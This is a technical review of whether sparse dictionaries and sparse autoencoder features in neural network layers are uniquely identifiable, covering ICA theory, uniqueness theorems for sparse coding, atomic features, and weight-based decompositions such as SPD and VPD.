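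Non-Gaussian sources remove this freedom. Comon's 1994 theorem on *independent component analysis* (ICA) shows that if at most one source is Gaussian, the data determine *A* up to the order, scale and sign of its columns. Take two sources that are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and (*s*₂ − *s*₁)/√2. These are uncorrelated but not independent, because one is zero exactly when the other isn't. The data therefore rule out the rotated axes.

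Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof of uniqueness for sources with smooth densities. After a standard rescaling, any two candidate sets of source axes differ only by a rotation. Independence makes the logarithm of the density a sum of one function per source, so the matrix of its second derivatives is diagonal along the source axes at every point. For Gaussian sources, every diagonal entry is −1 everywhere, and the matrix is diagonal along any perpendicular axes. For other distributions the entries vary, so at some point they all differ, and there the matrix is diagonal along only one set of perpendicular axes.

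If the four equally common coloured shapes form a flat square, ICA selects colour and shape. If they form a tetrahedron, ICA does not determine one decomposition. Colour, shape and their product are then independent in pairs but not all together, since any two determine the third, so the layer is not a linear mixture of three independent sources. We can still describe it as a nonlinear function of any two of them.

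### Nonlinear mixtures

Nonlinear mixtures generally have this kind of ambiguity. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace it to a construction that Darmois published in 1952 and that Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised in 1999. For example, height and weight are dependent, but we can replace weight with a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height, this percentile is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so it's independent of height, and together the two numbers determine weight. Height and this percentile therefore qualify as independent sources. Weight and the height percentile among people of the same weight also qualify, and we could have started from some function of both height and weight instead. Since we can stretch each source to have any distribution, assumptions about the sources' separate distributions don't help us choose among these pairs.

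The same problem arises in work on *disentanglement*, the search for representations in which each coordinate tracks one independent factor behind the data. Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that data alone cannot identify the factors of an arbitrary generative model. One can convert each factor to a standard normal variable by matching percentiles, apply a rotation whose matrix has no zero entries, and convert back. The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones and can generate the same data. But changing one old factor changes every new one, so a representation that separates the old factors must mix the new ones (Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, 2021).

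*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that infinite data would not help, but that real data may have structure, ignored by the theorem, that favours one solution. The theorem covers only independent factors, though *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says a similar result should hold for dependent ones.

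Order in time is one kind of extra structure. Darmois's construction treats the samples as unrelated. If each source has its own pattern over time, the present value of each source must also be independent of the later values of every other source, which adds many constraints. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved in 2017 that with enough dependence over time and enough non-Gaussianity, these constraints determine the sources up to permutation and a monotonic rescaling of each. Something similar might apply to language models, which also process text in sequence, but I doubt that the features of a text are independent enough, because its language, topic and style usually depend on one another.

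### How sparsity removes the rotation

The basic form of ICA has as many sources as dimensions, so it doesn't cover superposition, but sparsity does. Suppose we plot the activation vectors of a two-dimensional layer. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance give a round cloud, which looks the same from every angle. If instead at most one of two features is active on each input, with varying strength, the points lie along two rays from the origin. A dictionary of two directions that describes every point with a single element must have one direction along each ray. For example, if the rays lie along perpendicular axes and we rotate those axes by ten degrees, a point at (3, 0) gets the coordinates (2.95, −0.52) and needs two elements.

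Three features at 120 degrees to each other give three rays, and we can read all three directions from the dots even though the sheet has only two dimensions.

If two features can be active at once, identifying them takes more dimensions. In three dimensions, the activations lie on planes through the origin, one for each pair of features, and a feature's direction is the line where its planes meet. But with four features, the plane of features 1 and 2 also meets the plane of features 3 and 4 in a line, which belongs to no feature. In four dimensions, if the feature directions are linearly independent, those two planes meet only at the origin.

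### Uniqueness of sparse dictionaries

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version. Let *x* = *Az*, where the columns of *A* are *m* directions and the code *z* has at most *k* nonzero entries. *A* meets the *spark condition* if different codes of this kind always give different vectors, or equivalently, if any 2*k* of its directions are linearly independent. Suppose *A* meets this condition, and every set of *k* features occurs together often enough and with sufficiently varied strengths. Then any dictionary of *m* directions, whether or not it is assumed to meet the spark condition, must match *A* up to order and scale if it reproduces the data with at most *k* active directions at a time.

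For *k* = 1, one activation vector per feature is enough. Each vector must be a multiple of a single direction in the competing dictionary. Two features cannot match the same competing direction, because their own directions would then be parallel, which the spark condition forbids. So the *m* features match the *m* competing directions one to one.

For larger *k*, the proof first matches subspaces. The competing decomposition has only C(*m*, *k*) sets of *k* elements, so if enough vectors come from the same *k* features, at least *k* of those vectors must use the same set. That set and the *k* features then span the same subspace, and a combinatorial argument recovers the individual directions from the subspaces.

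The data requirements are large. Drawing *k* + 1 vectors with random strengths from every set of *k* features is enough to determine one decomposition, with probability 1. With 512 directions and three active features, that is about 89 million vectors. With 32 active features, there are about 7 × 10^50 sets to draw from.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. For dictionaries without superposition, *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites results in which about *r* log *r* random samples suffice for *r* directions when at most on the order of √*r* elements are active. It also criticises a condition in earlier theory that excludes coincidental alignments, on the grounds that it "basically means that uniqueness is assumed from the start".

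Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, relaxed the requirement that every combination occur. Roughly, it is enough that the combinations containing a given feature share no other feature, and that every feature appears in equally many combinations. For example, if 16 features are arranged in a 4 × 4 grid and only whole rows or whole columns are active together, eight combinations suffice instead of all 1,820, though each must occur with 5,461 sufficiently varied sets of strengths. The theorem also allows for noise. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered directions is proportional to it. If a researcher tries 18 directions instead of 16, the theorem still guarantees the recovery of 14 features.

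This relaxed version fits the coloured shapes well. Suppose "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" have four linearly independent directions. Red never occurs with blue, nor square with circle, but the four remaining pairs meet the condition. If the strengths of colour and shape vary separately, seven activation vectors per object, 28 in all, are enough to single out these directions among dictionaries with four directions and at most two active at a time. If every strength is always 1, more vectors don't help, because each object gives the same vector every time and a dictionary with one direction per object reproduces the data just as well. The uniqueness theorems therefore don't contradict the counting arguments based on tetrahedra, where attributes are only on or off.

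Wentworth's argument does not undermine the theorems either, because it concerns sparse connections between layers, while the theorems concern sparse codes for the activation vectors. Rewriting the vectors in another basis turns *x* into *Mx* and *A* into *MA* but leaves the codes *z* unchanged. Hillar and Sommer describe earlier work in which researchers compressed small patches of natural images into half as many random measurements as pixels and trained a sparse dictionary on these measurements. The learned directions looked like noise, but the codes still matched those for the uncompressed patches, and correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the familiar edge-like patterns.

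A uniqueness theorem applies to dictionaries that already reproduce the data, and does not guarantee that training will find one. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove such a guarantee for one SAE training algorithm. They model activation vectors as random sparse sums of feature directions with nonnegative coefficients, and allow more features than dimensions. The algorithm adjusts each SAE neuron's bias, the constant added before its nonlinearity, so that the neuron is active on a small but nonzero fraction of inputs. Under further conditions on the model, the algorithm provably recovers all the features. They believe it is the first SAE training method with such a guarantee. The proof covers data sampled from their model, so applying it to a language model requires evidence that the language model's activations have this form.

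### Atomic features

All of these theorems limit the competitor to a given number of active elements. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, consider what happens when both the size of the dictionary and the number of active elements can vary. They start from one postulate about a function *f* that turns each input *x* into an activation vector:

*f*(*x*) = *Az*(*x*) for every input *x*.

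The matrix *A* has *M* unit-length columns, called atomic directions, and *z*(*x*) lists the activations of the corresponding atomic features, or atoms. These activations are never negative, and at most *K* are nonzero on any input (*K*-sparsity). *A* must also satisfy a stronger form of the spark condition, the *lower restricted isometry property*, which requires a fixed γ > 0 such that ‖*Av*‖ ≥ γ‖*v*‖ for every *v* with at most 2*K* nonzero entries. Two *K*-sparse codes that differ a lot therefore cannot produce nearly the same vector. Every competing dictionary must meet the same kind of requirement at its own sparsity level.

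The theorem also assumes that *z* is *rich*, meaning that for any *K* atoms, no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the combinations of strengths with which they occur together. For *K* = 2, the pairs of strengths must not all lie on finitely many lines through the origin. If "French" and "legal" were always equally strong, or one were always twice as strong as the other, *z* would not be rich.

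Now let a competing dictionary have *m* directions and at most *k* active elements on any input. Peng and colleagues call it *efficient* if it meets any one of these conditions:

- *m* = *M* and *k* = *K*
- *k* < *K*
- *m* < *M* and *k* < 2*K*

The theorem is that if *z* is rich, any efficient dictionary that reproduces *f* exactly is the atomic dictionary, up to order. It follows that every exact dictionary needs at least *K* active elements on some input. An exact dictionary with fewer than *M* directions needs at least 2*K* on some input. The theorem does not rule out other exact dictionaries that have *M* or more directions and allow more than *K* active elements.

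Peng and colleagues illustrate the pressure towards atoms with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort as long as the two occur together. To describe a tree on its own, the person has to add a second word, "nosidewalk", and say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". This vocabulary is no smaller than "tree" and "sidewalk", but it takes two words instead of one to describe an isolated tree.

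### Why a smaller dictionary needs twice as many elements

The proof is a matching argument. Richness implies that any *K* atomic directions lie in the span of some *k* directions of the competitor. Each atomic direction is therefore a combination of at most *k* competing directions, and the competitor's isometry property makes this combination unique. We draw the atomic directions on the left and the competing directions on the right, and connect each atomic direction to the competing directions in its combination, which we call its neighbours.

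Assume that *k* < 2*K*. Any group of up to 2*K* atoms is linearly independent and lies in the span of its neighbours, so it has at least as many neighbours as members. Because *k* competing directions suffice for any group of up to *K* atoms, such a group has at most *k* neighbours, and therefore at most 2*K* − 1.

Hall's marriage theorem gives every atom a competing direction of its own if every group of atoms has at least as many neighbours as members. Suppose some group has fewer, and take a smallest such group. It has at least 2*K* + 1 atoms and one fewer neighbour than atoms. We can then join its atoms into a tree, a connected network without loops, in which each link stands for a different neighbour shared by the two linked atoms. Take a connected piece of the tree with 2*K* + 1 atoms and 2*K* links, and colour its atoms black and white so that linked atoms differ in colour. One colour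 has at most *K* atoms, but every link touches an atom of that colour, so these atoms have at least 2*K* neighbours, which contradicts the limit of 2*K* − 1. Hence every atom gets its own competing direction, and the competitor has at least *M* directions.

Peng and colleagues prove an often much stronger bound that holds for almost every choice of directions. With *d* dimensions and *M* atoms, a dictionary of *m* > *d* directions must allow at least 1 + (*d* − 1)(*M* − *m*)/*M* active elements per input. In 3,072 dimensions with 100,000 atoms, a dictionary that leaves out a tenth of the directions needs at least 309 active elements for some input, however few the atomic dictionary needs.

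### Dictionaries that are too small

Nobody knows how many atoms a language model has, if it has any, and an SAE probably has fewer latents than that. Peng and colleagues therefore also prove a *recovery principle* for undersized dictionaries that reproduce the data only approximately. It assumes that:

- exactly *K* atoms are active on each input
- whenever one atom is active, any other given atom is absent with at least some fixed probability
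- the strengths of the active atoms vary over the whole range from 0 to 1, with a joint density between two positive constants

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that atom *i* is active, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms except the *m* most common. Any dictionary of *m* directions with at most *K* active elements recovers every atom for which *p*ᵢ ≥ *C* · *T*(*m*), provided its squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible. The constant *C* depends on neither *m* nor *M*. An atom is recovered if some latent points in nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same inputs.

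The difficulty in the proof is that a dictionary might describe different sums of the same *K* atoms with different sets of latents. Under the isometry property, nearby activation vectors must have similar codes, so there is a region in which the dictionary uses a single set of *K* latents. This set must span nearly the same subspace as the atoms. Intersecting several such subspaces isolates each atom.

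The guarantee is weak in practice. If atom frequencies fall off as *i*^(−α) with α > 1, the number of atoms it covers grows as *m*^(1 − 1/α). For α = 2, doubling that number takes four times as many latents, and the growth disappears as α approaches 1, which is roughly the exponent for word frequencies in ordinary text. The constant *C* is an even bigger problem. With *K* = 32, the smallest value in Peng and colleagues' main experiments, the steps of the proof give a *C* above 10^3,000 even with the most favourable values of the other parameters. The condition then holds only if the dictionary has room for practically every atom that occurs. Constants in proofs are often far from the best possible, and simulations by Peng and colleagues recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees. But because the theorem guarantees so little, support for the recovery principle at realistic sizes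 has to come from experiments.

The principle gives two testable predictions. Larger dictionaries should keep the common features of smaller ones, and dictionaries trained on different datasets should share the features common in both datasets. Peng and colleagues found many such matches in two text-embedding models.

### Parents and children

The second assumption fails for hierarchies, because "animal" is always active when "dog" is. Peng and colleagues treat this case separately, using families of one parent and two children. When a family is active, its parent and exactly one child are active, and each child has at least a fixed minimum probability of being the active one. If the family is common enough, a dictionary with near-optimal error has a separate latent for the parent and each child, and each latent is active on nearly the same inputs as its feature.

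The directions, however, are no longer unique. Suppose an input contains "animal" with strength 2 and "dog" with strength 1. Then

2*a*(animal) + 1*a*(dog) = 2.5*a*(animal) + 1[*a*(dog) − 0.5*a*(animal)],

where each *a* is a direction. The new "dog" direction has lost part of "animal", and the activation of "animal" has grown to compensate. Both latents are active on exactly the same inputs as before. The data thus determine when each feature is active, but not its direction or strength.

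This account also explains why a broad feature might disappear from a dictionary and come back. With room for one direction per family, the best choice is a blend that is active for every animal. With room for two, it is "animal plus dog" and "animal plus cat", and no latent covers animals in general. With room for three, "animal" can return alongside "dog" and "cat". A large enough dictionary can therefore contain several levels of a concept tree at once.

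### Whether real layers meet the assumptions

Even the geometric condition, the spark condition, is hard to check. Deciding whether a given matrix satisfies it is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. Almost all matrices satisfy it if the layer has at least 2*k* dimensions, but the directions in a trained network may not resemble those in a random matrix. For example, the condition fails if "red" and "blue" are opposite directions, as in the table of coloured shapes, because opposite directions are linearly dependent.

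The assumption that activations are exact sums is another idealisation. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem allows for error, but only below a threshold that depends on the unknown dictionary. SAEs leave some reconstruction error, and part of it might come from structure that isn't a sparse sum at all. Some researchers have found features arranged in curves or other higher-dimensional shapes. Peng and colleagues reply that correlations among the activations of ordinary atoms can produce such shapes. This makes the shapes compatible with the postulate, but doesn't show that atoms are the better description.

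A researcher also has to choose the sparsity limit without knowing *K*. If the limit is too low, an exact description is impossible and the latents tend to blend atoms. If it is 2*K* or more, the theorem no longer excludes smaller exact dictionaries. In simulations, Peng and colleagues found some tolerance for a wrong limit, but their recovery principle assumes that the limit is exactly *K* and that every input has *K* active atoms. The second assumption is unrealistic, because the number of meaningful features surely differs between a one-word prompt and a page of legal argument.

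I think the assumption about combinations is the least realistic. Richness requires every set of *K* atoms to occur together, including atoms that exclude each other. It also can't strictly hold for a language model when *K* is 2 or more. The model's vocabulary and input length are finite, so it has finitely many inputs, and finitely many points lie on finitely many lines. A large finite set of varied strengths would still rule out competing decompositions up to a given size, but the number needed grows as fast as in Hillar and Sommer's theorem. The recovery principle is weaker because it only requires atoms to be separable in pairs, but like richness, it excludes features that are simply on or off.

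Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of their uniqueness theorem could count as evidence against the postulate. If a model had atoms that any exact and efficient dictionary must contain, one might expect SAEs to agree more than they do. They respond with the recovery principle, which allows small dictionaries to differ on rare atoms while agreeing on common ones.

### Unique but unused variables

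Even if a layer met all the assumptions, the unique dictionary might not consist of the variables the network uses. For example, if a layer encodes two independent non-Gaussian sources and the next layer uses only their sum, ICA returns the two sources rather than the sum.

Uniqueness theorems, like other methods based only on activations, don't use the later weights, which would show which decomposition the network uses. Shi and colleagues distinguish the claim that a feature is present in a representation from stronger claims about its role in the computation, which require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour. A network may even have circuits that read two different dictionaries from the same layer, in which case a theorem that singles out one dictionary misses the computation that uses the other.

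## Toy networks: which decomposition the computation uses

Nobody knows in advance which variables a trained language model uses, so researchers have no known answer against which to check a decomposition of its layers. In constructed cases, they know all or most of the answer. A researcher can specify a network's features and circuits on paper, generate activation vectors from chosen features, or train a tiny network on a task so simple that its solution seems obvious.

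### Animals and attributes

Lucius Bushnaq, who worked on most of the computation-based methods described below, devised a hypothetical example in which circuits read two different dictionaries from the same layer. A language model has directions for 1,000 animals, all inside a 50-dimensional subspace of one layer's activation space. The same subspace contains directions for 50 attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length. Each animal's direction is a weighted sum of attribute directions, so "elephant" is a particular combination of attribute values. Some circuits read an animal's direction to look up facts about that animal. Others read an attribute's direction. For example, one circuit might use furriness to predict problems for people with allergies, and the circuits that read size might also use it for houses and economies.

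Let the attribute directions *e*₁, …, *e*₅₀ be perpendicular and of length 1, and let the elephant direction be

*g* = *g*₁*e*₁ + *g*₂*e*₂ + … + *g*₅₀*e*₅₀,

also of length 1. A typical weight is then about 1/√50 ≈ 0.14 in size. A circuit for elephant facts computes the dot product of *g* with the activation vector. In a diagram whose units are animals, this circuit has one connection, and in a diagram whose units are attributes it has 50. A circuit that reads size has one connection to the attributes but 1,000 to the animals, because every animal has a size.

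If we put all 1,050 directions in one dictionary, the terms add up to 2*a* instead of the activation vector *a*, because the animal terms sum to *a* and so do the attribute terms. Halving every coefficient corrects the sum but adds connections to the diagram. The circuit for elephant facts now gets half of its input from "elephant" and half from the 50 attributes, while the circuit for size gets half from "size" and half from the 1,000 animals. With 100 circuits of each kind, and ignoring the small overlaps between different animals, the connections are as follows.

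| Units in the diagram | 100 animal circuits | 100 attribute circuits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 100 | 100,000 | 100,100 |
| Attributes | 5,000 | 100 | 5,100 |
| Both, at half strength | 5,100 | 100,100 | 105,200 |
| Whatever each circuit reads | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Every feature in this example has its own direction, and a circuit can read the feature by projecting onto that direction. The example shows that we need an extra assumption to conclude that the features, each multiplied by its direction, add up to the activation vector. Bushnaq suspects that this assumption often fails, since a language model contains many circuits and they have no obvious reason to share a basis, but he offered no measurements to support this.

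### Whether the attributes are the real units

Some readers replied that the attributes are the real units and the animals are just common combinations of them. If a rabbit had the same 50 attribute values as an elephant, their activation vectors would be identical. A model with a proper concept of an elephant could represent a small, furry, pink elephant with no trunk and distinguish it from a rabbit with the same attributes.

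Bushnaq accepts that the animals in his example are nothing more than their attributes. But the circuits for animal facts respond to particular directions, and a diagram that shows only attributes hides this. Neurons are basic units in the same sense as attributes, because every feature is a combination of neurons, and this is why diagrams of neurons are hard to understand. The layer can also represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" direction to the "elephant" direction. The two directions interfere by about 0.14, no more than two random directions would in 50 dimensions.

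Another reader imagined fine-tuning the model on how many points each animal's name scores in Scrabble. New circuits might detect an elephant's old attributes plus a new one for its score, while the old circuits would still detect only the old attributes. Labelling both combinations "elephant" would miss this difference. Bushnaq agrees that a good tool should identify two related but distinct directions. He adds that the same thing could happen in a model that has a dedicated elephant direction.

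Bushnaq also suggested a version with 100 dimensions, 50 for the attributes and 50 for random vectors that label the animals. He expected the same difficulty to arise but said he should double-check. Whether it arises depends on which part of an animal's direction the circuits read. If the circuits for animal facts read only the labels, a dictionary of 1,000 labels and 50 attributes gives every circuit a single connection, and the objectors are right. If they read the whole direction, each animal-fact circuit again needs connections to 50 attributes as well as a label. Reading the whole direction has an advantage, because random directions overlap by about 0.10 in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.14 in the 50 label dimensions, so Bushnaq's expectation is at least plausible.

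### Structure that later layers ignore

The Apollo Research critique that gave the coloured-shapes example describes three other ways activations can mislead. In one, a network receives a pair of numbers that always lies on the same complicated curve, but treats the two numbers as unrelated. Its activation vectors still trace the curve, so an SAE could learn latents for positions along it, even though the network doesn't use the relation between the numbers.

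Even when the network uses a curve, it may divide the curve differently than an SAE does. An SAE with 500 latents could cover a curve in ten dimensions with 500 short segments. The network might approximate the same curve with 100 directions, spaced closely where its later computations need precision and widely elsewhere. Most of the SAE's latents would then have no counterpart among the network's directions. SAEs trained on the input to the first layer of the language model GPT-2 small do break up the curve that encodes a word's position in the text.

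The critique's remaining problem concerns layers that approximate functions, as in the earlier example of ten ReLU neurons that together compute a square. A reader who tried this found that the main directions of variance in the activations were not the direction that mattered. The gradient of the output with respect to the activations gave the right direction immediately, because the output is a weighted sum *w*·*a*, whose gradient is *w*. The right direction is less obvious in a large layer. In the critique's hypothetical example, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons for each, and write the results to a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions. Each function occupies ten dimensions of the layer, only one of which might matter later, and the ten-dimensional spaces overlap. An SAE could find several directions for each function that all seem to concern the right subject,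 but miss the one that later layers read.

### Red squares and the value of a readable description

In the coloured-shapes example, sparsity favours one latent per object, although later layers read colour and shape separately. Adjusting the strength of the sparsity penalty is unlikely to help, because using one latent per object always leaves fewer latents active. A researcher could build a preference for separate attributes into the method, but would have to know beforehand that this was right.

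The bias can also favour attributes over pairs. If each picture contains three colours and three shapes in every pairing, a dictionary of pairs has nine active latents and a dictionary of attributes has six. A well-tuned SAE would learn the attributes, which would be the wrong choice if later layers use the pairs.

One reader thought the critique exaggerated the problem, because either description shows what the layer represents. Everything red in the example is a red square or a red circle, so someone who traces the effects of those two latents on later layers will learn the same thing as someone who traces the effects of "red". On this view, it makes no sense to ask which concepts the model "really" uses, because any description in human concepts is only a translation of the model's own representations.

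The critique's defenders answered that the same argument would justify studying neurons, since the neuron axes also contain every feature in some combination, without an SAE's reconstruction error. If a researcher must examine later layers to assemble the network's variables from the latents, they said, the decomposition has failed at its main purpose. The reader replied that a person can understand "red square" but usually can't interpret a neuron's activation.

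This reply is convincing if we only want to know whether a layer carries information about colour, but less so if we want to predict how the network will treat a red triangle when the data contained no triangles. A list of whole objects has no entry for a red triangle, even though a circuit that detects red will respond to it.

### SAEs on planted features

Artificial data allow a more direct test. Researchers choose the features, add up their directions to make activation vectors, train an SAE on those vectors, and compare its latents with the chosen features. A small calculation shows why the SAE can learn other features instead.

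Suppose a toy dataset has two features with perpendicular directions *u* and *v* of length 1. A third of the inputs contain only *u*, a third contain only *v* and a third contain both, always at strength 1. A dictionary of two latents is fitted to these inputs, but only one latent may be active on each input, so its L0 is too low. If the latents are *u* and *v*, the squared error is 1 on the inputs with both features and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.333. Keeping *v* and turning the other latent 31.7 degrees from *u* towards *v* lowers the average to (3 − √5)/6 ≈ 0.127, because the turned latent approximates both *u* and *u* + *v*. Training that minimises the error therefore favours a latent that mixes the two features. The amount of mixing depends on how often the features occur together. If 2% of the inputs contain both and 49% contain each one alone, the best angle is only 2.3 degrees.

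If L0 is too high, training no longer favours the planted directions. When two latents can be active on every input, any two independent directions in the plane reproduce the data exactly if their activations can have either sign. Shi and colleagues note a similar tendency in TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. As that number approaches the width of the layer, the latents come to resemble principal components. They also cite an analysis by Cui and colleagues (2025), in which recovery succeeds only within a narrow range of sparsity.

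Feature hierarchies can produce wrong latents even at a sensible L0. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions, every feature has strength 1, and a quarter of the animals are dogs. The planted dictionary uses two latents for a dog and one for any other animal, or 1.25 on average. If the "dog" latent points along "animal plus dog" instead, it can reproduce a dog by itself. The average falls to 1 with no loss of accuracy, but the "animal" latent no longer activates on dogs. Researchers call this *absorption*, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

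When feature strengths vary, the "dog" direction may come out wrong even if the "animal" latent stays active. Accurate reconstruction does not determine this direction, as with the families of features discussed earlier, and the L1 penalty can favour the wrong one. For a dog whose "animal" strength is 2 and whose "dog" strength is 1, the penalty is 3 with the planted directions but 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 if the "dog" direction is tilted towards "animal".

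The usual test for absorption in language models uses spelling. A latent for "starts with S" should be active on every such word, but it may be inactive on a word that has its own latent, if that latent already includes the first letter. Bussmann and colleagues (2025, reviewed by Shi and colleagues) reduced absorption on this test from 0.49 to 0.05 in the language model Gemma-2-2B. They used a Matryoshka SAE, whose first few latents must reconstruct the activations on their own. A general latent among those few must therefore cover dogs even if a later latent is specific to them. This SAE explained two percentage points less of the variance at the same sparsity. The method assumes that features form a hierarchy, and it did no better than other designs on models trained to play board games, where researchers know some of the features in advance.

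### Choosing directions by their effects

An SAE can also be trained to take later layers into account. End-to-end training replaces the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the rest of the network, and penalises changes in its output. In one case that Shi and colleagues describe, an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one direction of high variance, while an end-to-end SAE that also preserved the activations of later layers used two. Disrupting that direction barely affected the output, except at the first position in the text. But preserving the output alone constrains the latents only loosely, and SAEs trained only for this learned different latents from different seeds.

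*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a layer has at most as many features as dimensions. Working backwards from the output, its method deletes directions in which a layer's activations hardly vary and rescales the rest to have equal variance. It then measures how each direction affects the next layer, rotates the axes onto the directions with the strongest effects, and deletes those with none.

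The method did well on a small image classifier. In all five training runs, it needed fewer connections between layers than principal component analysis, and it found a single direction for telling animals from vehicles. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the activation along this direction to its average for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports their interpretation. Results were mixed on networks trained to add numbers modulo 113. On GPT-2 small, the new axes were no easier to interpret than principal components. A few axes of either kind corresponded to position in the text, but most of the others the researchers examined had no clear meaning.

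### Splitting the weights instead

A more radical option is to decompose the weights and let the directions follow from them. The basic piece is a matrix *uv*ᵀ, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ. Applied to an activation vector *a*, it gives *u*(*v*·*a*), so it reads one direction, *v*, and writes the result along another, *u*. Such a matrix has rank one. A *parameter decomposition* writes the weight matrix as a sum of these pieces, or of larger components built from them:

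*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

In Bushnaq's example, a piece for elephant facts can have *v* = *g*, and a piece for allergies can have the furriness direction as its *v*. The pieces only have to sum to the weights, so their reading directions need not form a dictionary for the activation vectors, and nothing gets counted twice.

Splitting the weights also handles the arbitrary choice of basis for a layer. If we replace *a* with *Ma*, we replace *W* with *WM*⁻¹, and each piece becomes *u*(*v*ᵀ*M*⁻¹). Its output on the new activation vector is *u*(*v*ᵀ*M*⁻¹*Ma*) = *u*(*v*·*a*), the same as before. An exact split of the weights in one basis is therefore equally good in any other.

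Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, describe an earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It looks for components with three properties:

- faithfulness: they add up to the network's original weights
- minimality: each input needs as few of them as possible
- simplicity: each has low rank and involves few layers.

For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It keeps the *k* components with the largest estimates, runs the network again with only those, and trains them to reproduce the original output. Other loss terms make the components sum to the original network's weights and penalise high rank. APD needs a lot of memory and compute because every component is as large as the whole network. It also requires a good guess for *k*, and its gradient estimates can be inaccurate.

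### Random removal

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) was designed to avoid these difficulties. It is simpler mainly because it uses only rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, each inside a single weight matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns. For every input, a small trained network assigns each subcomponent a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between *g* and 1, so a subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 can be scaled by any amount from 0 to 1.

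Training combines these losses:

- a faithfulness loss, the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents
- a reconstruction loss, which measures how far the random multipliers change the network's output (SPD adds a version that alters one layer at a time)
- a minimality loss, the sum of *g*^*p* over all subcomponents for some fixed *p* > 0.

The minimality loss pushes importances towards 0, and the reconstruction loss pushes them back up wherever removal does damage. SPD scales the unimportant subcomponents by random multipliers, which is a stronger test than deleting them all at once. If two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the same output, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one shifts the output by 5. Random multipliers scale the two by different amounts, which also shifts the output, so SPD has to count both as important.

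### What the toy networks showed

Bushnaq and colleagues first applied SPD to the toy network from the discussion of superposition, which represents five features in two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its first weight matrix has five columns, one for each feature's direction. SPD could use up to 20 subcomponents but used five, each matching one column. The subcomponents and their matching columns had an average cosine similarity of 1.000 and an average length ratio of 0.993. APD had found components about 10% too short. Results were similar for a version with 40 features in ten dimensions.

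They then inserted an identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, between the two steps of the network. An SAE or a similar dictionary could describe this trivial step with more and more latents, each narrower than the last. APD failed on this network, but SPD used two subcomponents for the two dimensions and left the rest near zero.

A harder test used a network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs, which learned to output *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each input *x*. The network had to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, so it spread each function over several neurons. SPD and APD both split the weights going into the neurons into 100 parts, one per function. For the weights coming out of the neurons, APD found 100 components, roughly one per function, but SPD found 50 subcomponents. These were active together on almost every input, which suggests that they form a single component of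 rank 50.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of a poorly chosen *k*. SPD did match the network's behaviour more closely, but they admit that they had originally considered both answers possible. The researchers chose the task but not the mechanism the network learned, so the correct decomposition was not fully known even for this network of 50 neurons. SPD's result also depends on the weight given to the minimality loss. When that weight was too high, SPD also split the outgoing matrix into roughly one subcomponent per function, and its reconstruction was worse.

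SPD recovered the same kind of structure when the neurons were spread over two or three layers, where a single function involves weights in several matrices. The results for these networks depended somewhat on the random seed.

### A small language model

After researchers had tried SPD on a single layer of GPT-2 small, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), still removes subcomponents at random, but it also searches for the combination of removals that most harms the output. Another new loss penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs.

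VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents and ended up using about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one position in the text. Many have a recognisable role. For example, one responds to the word "it", another to forms of "to be", and their interaction helps the model detect phrases such as "it is". These subcomponents belong to an attention layer, which moves information between positions using several parallel units called heads. Most are spread over all the heads, so studying one head at a time would show only fragments of them.

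VPD did not split its subcomponents when given more capacity. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the capacity from half to four times that of the main run, and VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents each time, by a slightly stricter count. In the transcoders they used for comparison, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input, the number of latents in use grew roughly in line with the transcoder's size.

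They attribute the difference to the requirement that any combination of unimportant subcomponents be removable. If a method splits one mechanism into many narrow versions and marks only one as important on each input, random multipliers will leave some of the others switched on, which will distort the output.

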